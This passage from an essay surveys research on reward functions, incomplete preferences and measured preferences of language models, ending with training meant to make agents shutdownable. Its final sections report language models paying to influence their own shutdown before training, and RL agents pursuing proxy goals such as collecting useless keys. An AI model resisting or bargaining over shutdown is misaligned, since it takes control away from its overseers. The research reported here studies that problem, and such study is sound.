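where β sets how much the reward counts. Suppose the original model answers "Love" 80 per cent of the time and "Freedom" 20 per cent, β is 1, and the reward model scores "Freedom" one point higher. After training, the language model will still answer "Love" about 60 per cent of the time. An agent that maximised the reward would answer "Freedom" every time.

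### Goals that a reward can't express

According to the *reward hypothesis*, we can think of every goal as maximising the expected total of a single number that the agent receives step by step. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) urge researchers to treat this hypothesis more cautiously. They rely on the proof in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* that a Markov reward can capture someone's preferences if and only if those preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms, completeness among them, and a further condition about time. So anyone who writes a goal as a reward assumes that the goal ranks every pair of outcomes, though it might not.

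Abel and colleagues think rewards may not capture some goals, because some things may not be comparable on a single scale. Their examples are happiness and justice, and a walk on the beach and breakfast. They cite the philosopher Ruth Chang's remark that a stick can't simply be greater than a billiard ball, only greater in some respect, such as mass or length. They accept that researchers will use rewards, but want them to notice what they lose by doing so and to consider other ways of stating goals, such as constraints.

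No single reward function can express the preferences of the paperclip agent that weighs a unit of harm at somewhere between a tenth and half of a paperclip. An engineer who wanted to build it with an ordinary reward would have to choose one weight, and would then be training an agent for a different goal. This supports the path-choice objector's complaint that somebody has to make a judgement when writing the function. The trained agent might still have incomplete preferences, because it need not adopt the reward as its goal. In CoinRun, for example, the reward ranked every outcome, but the agent learned to run to the right rather than pursue the coin.

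### Minecraft and the orthogonality thesis

Jessica Taylor, who proposed the obliqueness thesis, has argued in an online comment that reinforcement learning favours some goals over others. Her example is the video game Minecraft, where rewarding an agent only for beating the game fails in practice. An agent rewarded for exploring and finding new resources is much more likely to win, even though its reward doesn't represent winning. She concludes that reinforcement learning is a "non-orthogonal architecture", and suspects that almost every architecture is non-orthogonal. She suggests that evolution may have worked similarly, by giving animals more immediate aims than having as many descendants as possible.

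Langosco and colleagues similarly note, citing earlier work, that agents with limited experience or computing power often earn more of the true reward when they train on a substitute for it.

The likely reason is that an agent that starts out acting almost at random will hardly ever beat Minecraft, so a reward for winning gives it almost nothing to learn from. This makes it hard to become good at the game, but an agent that was already good could choose the paths that help it win without wanting resources for their own sake. Engineers can also add intermediate rewards without changing which behaviour is best, by using potential-based shaping and taking the bonuses back at the end of the game. If the agent keeps the bonuses, it may earn more reward by gathering resources forever than by winning.

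Even when engineers reward only the final aim, an agent may pick up an intermediate one. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in mazes where it needed keys to open chests and earned reward only for the chests. In training, chests outnumbered keys by two to one, so collecting every key was a good policy. When they reversed the proportions, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though half of them were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the corner of the screen, where pictures showed the keys it already had. Brown and Young found that early goals can survive later training, so training an agent on resources first and on winning later may not remove the goal of gathering resources.

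Taylor regards the claim that some architecture can combine intelligence with any goal as the strongest version of the orthogonality thesis, and she grants that her argument doesn't rule it out. Her argument is a bigger problem for people who apply the thesis to the systems engineers actually build. In her longer essay, Taylor notes that some combinations of intelligence and goal might be possible but much less likely than others, and Minecraft is a good example of how that could happen.

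It is weaker evidence against the strong form of the thesis. Taylor takes the strong form to imply that a program for an agent with a given intelligence and goal need not be much longer than a program for the intelligence plus a description of the goal. A program for an agent that plays Minecraft superbly and wants only to win might be no longer than a program for one that also loves exploring, even if reinforcement learning would almost never find the first program.

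The gaps in what training settles are therefore compatible with the orthogonality thesis. The CoinRun agent illustrates the thesis on a tiny scale, since it combined skill at dodging enemies with the pointless goal of moving right, although that skill is a long way from superintelligence. The gaps do undermine the assumption that a trained system has a complete utility function, let alone the one its engineers had in mind. But they don't rescue premise 3 of the path-choice objection, because if the lorry always turns left at the strange junction, it is following a disposition it already has, and if it turns at random, it is merely picking.

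## Measured preferences of language models

Researchers can ask a language model directly which of two outcomes it would prefer, which they can't do with an agent in a maze. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) made the best-known attempt to build a utility function from the answers. They compiled 500 short descriptions of outcomes, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth, and asked 23 models from 2023–24, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to choose between pairs of them by replying A or B. These outcomes are closer to the propositions in Demski's framework than to complete world-histories, because a description like "You receive a kayak" leaves almost everything else about the world unspecified.

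By asking each question repeatedly and in both orders, Mazeika and colleagues estimated the probability that a model would choose one outcome over another. They then looked for utilities that would reproduce these probabilities. They used a *Thurstonian* model, in which the utility of an outcome varies randomly around an average. If outcome *x* has average utility μ(*x*) and variance σ²(*x*), then

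P(*x* over *y*) = Φ( [μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)] / √[σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)] ).

Here Φ turns a number into a probability, so 0 becomes 50 per cent, 1 becomes 84 per cent and 2 becomes 98 per cent. If a kayak averages 1 point more than a parrot, and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the kayak 84 per cent of the time.

The fitted utilities predicted choices not used to fit them better for larger models than for smaller ones. Larger models also had fewer cycles in their choices. For the largest models, cycles appeared in under 1 per cent of sampled triples, compared with a quarter for random answers. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its outcomes, even when the question gave no probabilities. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election was roughly the average of the utilities of each possible candidate winning.

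The evidence for completeness is weaker. Mazeika and colleagues measured how decisively each model chose, and found that larger models were more decisive and more consistent when the wording changed. They call decisiveness a proxy for completeness, but a model can have either one without the other. A model that was exactly indifferent between all 500 outcomes would have complete preferences but get the lowest possible score for decisiveness. Conversely, a model could have no ranking of most pairs and still look decisive, without producing cycles, if it always fell back on the outcome with the shorter description.

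### What a forced choice leaves open

As with people, forced choices alone can't reveal a gap in a model's preferences, because the standard way of reading preferences from choices assumes completeness, as *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) points out. An even split between two answers is also weak evidence of a gap, because it may come from indifference or noise instead.

Mazeika and colleagues asked GPT-4o to choose between $3,000 and a car. It answered "A", and answered "A" again when they swapped the two options. In either order, it chose the car over $1,000 and chose $10,000 over the car. They conclude that GPT-4o was indifferent between the car and $3,000, and that always picking "A" is how it expresses indifference. In support, they show that utilities fit the choices of many models much better after averaging over both orders, which turns a constant "A" into an even split.

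But the sums of money are too far apart to show whether the model is indifferent or has a gap in its preferences. By the small-improvement test, a model that is exactly indifferent at $3,000 should take the money at $3,100. If it still answered "A" in both orders at $3,100 and $3,500, a gap would be a better explanation. An offer of $10,000 is too big an improvement to distinguish the two.

Even a long run of "A" answers wouldn't prove a gap in the model's preferences, because a bias towards "A" can hide a weak preference. Suppose the letter A gets a bonus of 2 points whichever option it labels, and the model favours the car by 0.5. The model then leans towards "A" by 2.5 points when the car is option A and by 1.5 when the car is option B, so it answers "A" both times despite slightly preferring the car. Halving the difference between the two figures removes the bias and gives the preference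 for the car, 0.5.

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) makes this correction in a study of twelve models, including GPT-4o, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemma 4 31B. The models chose between investment portfolios, each described by an expected return and a standard deviation, which measures risk. As the researchers changed a portfolio step by step, the models' corrected scores moved smoothly in one direction. This looks more like a complete ranking than one with gaps, where the score would stay level over some of the steps. But a portfolio described by two numbers is much easier to rank than most things an agent might care about.

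When the two portfolios were identical, several models, including Claude 4.6 Sonnet, chose almost entirely by position. This supports Mazeika and colleagues' idea that models use position to deal with ties, though it doesn't show that every choice by position reflects a tie.

Buchanan and Foster also report a completeness score, which is the probability that a model replies with one of the letters on offer. This is different from completeness in decision theory. Most models scored close to 1, which shows only that they followed the instruction. Llama 3.1 70B gave about a quarter of its probability to other replies, which might have been the start of a refusal or just a formatting mark.

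### Swapping, rewording and "neither"

The basic finding of *Utility Engineering* holds for newer models. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated its procedure with seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. They asked about lives saved in different countries, religions and animal species, and about government policies. The fitted utilities predicted 94 per cent of held-out choices on average.

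Mazeika and colleagues also varied the questions they put to GPT-4o and its smaller version by translating them into six other languages, adding typing errors, rephrasing them, changing the option labels and placing them within logs of programming work. The resulting utilities correlated highly with the originals. However, across such a wide range of outcomes, the correlation can be high even if close calls are very unstable, because outcomes that are far apart in value will keep their order however the question is phrased.

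Moral choices appear to be much less stable. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, gave five models, including GPT-5.2 and Llama 4, pairs of short stories about moral violations such as disloyalty or emotional cruelty, and asked which was worse. Each model compared seven kinds of violation at six levels of severity and in two orders of presentation, which made 60 sets of choices across the five models. In 36 sets, the choices that a model made at least half the time formed a ranking, whereas random choices would do so in only about one set in 400. But only 8 sets, 6 of them from GPT-5.2, passed a stricter test, in which at least 90 per cent of the choices in every pair had to follow the ranking.

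Swapping the order within each pair changed the result in 26 of 30 cases. In one set, the Grok model's ranking mostly reversed, with physical harm moving from the worst violation to the second least bad. A model that answered purely by position would reverse its entire ranking when the order was swapped.

When Wasson and colleagues averaged over all severity levels and both option orders, four of the five models produced tidy and nearly identical rankings. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, this average ranking matched none of the model's separate sets. They conclude that averaging made the preferences look more orderly than they were. *Utility Engineering* also averages, so this result casts some doubt on its findings but doesn't refute them. Averaging over two orders is a reasonable way to remove a model's tendency to favour an option because of its position. Wasson and colleagues also averaged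 over different stories, and a model might reasonably rank disloyalty differently in a mild story and a serious one.

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) challenges the assumption that a model has one ranking plus noise. The researchers tested seven open-weight models, from OLMo 3 7B to Qwen 3.6 35B, using four wordings and both orders of the options. The models chose which of two people a runaway car should hit, which of two jokes was funnier, which city was larger and which isotope had the longer half-life. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete. Inconsistencies remained statistically significant for every model and task when the researchers held the wording and order fixed.

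One proposed explanation is that a model with cyclic preferences contains several consistent orderings and draws each answer from one of them. Majority voting can produce cycles in the same way even if every voter is consistent. In the car dilemmas, the effective number of orderings ranged from 1 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B. Needing several orderings doesn't have to mean that a model holds rival values, because OLMo 3 7B also needed about 4.9 to compare the populations of cities, where each question has only one correct answer.

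The statistical test in this study assumes that noise affects every option equally, while the Thurstonian model allows some utilities to vary more than others. Suppose three outcomes have average utilities of 2, 1 and 0. The first two hardly vary, and the third has a standard deviation of 10. A language model with these utilities would choose the first over the second almost every time, but over the third only about 58 per cent of the time. Chawla and colleagues' test would count this as a violation, although the outcomes have a definite ranking by average utility. A cycle like the one with the athlete is stronger evidence against such a ranking, because no Thurstonian model of this kind can produce it. Such cycles may be more common in their study than in *Utility Engineering* because their models are fairly small and many of the fifty jokes are close in quality.

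Models that act for people also have to judge what those people want. The difference between what someone would pay for two items should match the payment that would make them indifferent to swapping one for the other. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) checked whether models' estimates satisfy relations like this one, and concluded that no single utility function can faithfully summarise the estimates.

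Letting the model decline to rank two options, as Nielsen and Rigotti did with people, is an obvious improvement on forced choice, but it needs care. In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026) gave GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and an open model incomplete information about somebody's preferences, then asked questions that the information might not settle. Adding the answer "there is not enough information to decide" helped Gemini to identify unsettled comparisons, but it also led Claude to choose that answer when the information did settle the matter. A test of a model's own preferences would therefore need control questions, such as comparing an option with itself or with an obviously worse one.

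In the same study, the models often filled gaps in people's stated preferences and seldom said that they were making an assumption. Suppose a person ranks apples above pears, pears above plums and plums above figs. This doesn't settle whether they would rather have an apple and a fig or a pear and a plum. All four models almost always favoured the bundle with the single best item, even when it held only that item and the other bundle held twenty. An assistant that shops for someone on this basis is using a ranking of bundles that wasn't in the person's instructions, which is the sort of step the path-choice objector has in mind. But the models applied much the same rule throughout, so it looks more like a habit than a fresh judgement about each case.

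Most of these experiments also gave the models little chance to think. Wasson and colleagues switched reasoning off and read each choice from the first word or symbol of the reply, and Buchanan and Foster required a single letter. A model that can write out its reasons before answering might close some of the gaps found in these experiments, or discover new ones.

### From outcomes to means

Stated preferences between outcomes don't show how a model chooses a path. Mazeika and colleagues partly addressed this gap with 20 small scenarios, each with two possible starting situations and two possible results. For example, one situation might lead to the better result 70 per cent of the time, and the other 20 per cent. If the better result has a utility of 1 and the worse one 0, an agent that cares only about results should value the two situations at 0.7 and 0.2. The utilities of larger models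 fitted this pattern more closely. The fit was poor when the researchers substituted unrealistic probabilities, such as hard work making a promotion less likely. Larger models therefore seem to value some situations for what they lead to.

They also asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire in a particular museum. The largest models' answers matched the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. But an answer about which painting to save is still a statement about outcomes.

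Zhou and Ackerman tested whether these preferences affect the work a model does. They asked their seven models to write essays, grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese. The prompt described a competition whose sponsor would fund an outcome if the model's entry won. The outcome was sometimes near the top of that model's own ranking and sometimes near the bottom. Panels of other language models then judged the work without knowing which outcome was at stake.

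Entries written for a preferred outcome won 51.2 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could have done better, since entries written after an explicit appeal for effort won 76.8 per cent of the time. The stakes did have some effect, because when the sponsor would fund something plainly harmful, the entry won only 40.5 per cent of the time against one with no stated outcome. So the utilities predicted further answers to the same kind of question very well but did not predict how hard the model would work. Zhou and Ackerman report that in a related study by Slama and colleagues, models' preferences matched the advice they gave about donations but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks.

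The portfolio experiment is closer to a choice between paths, because a portfolio is a means to making money and the instructions don't say how much risk to take. Buchanan and Foster summarise each model's choices with the formula

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²),

where μ is the expected return in per cent, σ is the standard deviation and β measures dislike of risk. Every model disliked risk, but β ranged from about 0.0031 for Qwen3 8B to 0.0114 for Ministral 3 8B. The formula gives these values for two possible portfolios:

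| Portfolio | V if β = 0.0031 | V if β = 0.0114 |
|---|---|---|
| 8% return, standard deviation 20% | 6.6 | 2.7 |
| 12% return, standard deviation 35% | 7.8 | −3.6 |

An investor who gave both models the same instruction would probably get a riskier portfolio from Qwen than from Ministral. The instruction, like "make paperclips", leaves the path open, but each model already has a fairly steady attitude to risk that determines which one it chooses. Buchanan and Foster also trained Llama 3.1 8B towards two chosen values of β, and its choices matched them closely. A developer can therefore set the attitude to risk that the instruction leaves out, at least for simple portfolios.

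That attitude depends somewhat on which options are offered. Adding a third portfolio that was clearly worse than one of the others often changed how strongly a model favoured one of the original two. The order of preference was fairly stable, but such a shift could change the choice when two portfolios were almost equally good.

### Training agents to have gaps

Many researchers fear that advanced agents will resist shutdown, since an agent that keeps running can usually achieve more. Elliott Thornley, who argues that agents with incomplete preferences can avoid money pumps, proposes making agents' preferences incomplete on purpose. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley 2025) proposes training agents to have *preferences only between same-length trajectories*, or POST. Such an agent can rank two histories in which it runs for the same length of time, but it has no preference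 between a shorter history and a longer one.

Suppose a coin-collecting agent prefers a short run with three coins to a short run with two, but has no preference between either of these and a long run with two. As in Wentworth's pizza example, this lack of preference can't be indifference, or the third coin would be worth nothing. An agent that satisfies POST and cares about coins must therefore have incomplete preferences. An early version of *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, in which Thornley, Roman and colleagues report the first experiment, called the idea the "Incomplete Preferences Proposal".

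The training method reduces the reward when an agent repeats the same length of run. The agent does best by choosing the length at random, then collecting as many coins as it can in that time. No single reward function can express incomplete preferences. The method avoids this limitation by making the reward for one run depend on what the agent did in others. In the first experiment, simple agents on small grids learned to vary the length of their runs and to collect coins effectively.

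*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to deep neural network agents and to two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The agents in the grids could step on a button that lengthened the game (*Revisiting the shutdown problem*, 2026). The researchers compared the coins each agent collected with the most it could have collected in a game of that length, so an agent got no credit just for staying on longer.

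As in the experiments on people, random choice doesn't by itself show a gap in an agent's preferences, because an agent trained for variety may favour randomising. A more informative test is whether the agent will give something up to change the odds. An agent with no preference between a short run and a long one has no reason to give anything up to make the long one more likely.

Cullen and colleagues tested whether the language models would pay to influence when they were shut down, in situations unlike those in training. Before training, the average probability of paying was 0.62 for Qwen and 0.42 for Llama. Training reduced these figures to 0.30 and 0.23. For both models, paying was the most likely choice on more than half of the prompts before training and on 1 per cent or fewer afterwards. The training clearly weakened whatever had led the models to pay, but an agent that fully satisfied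 Thornley's condition would never pay.
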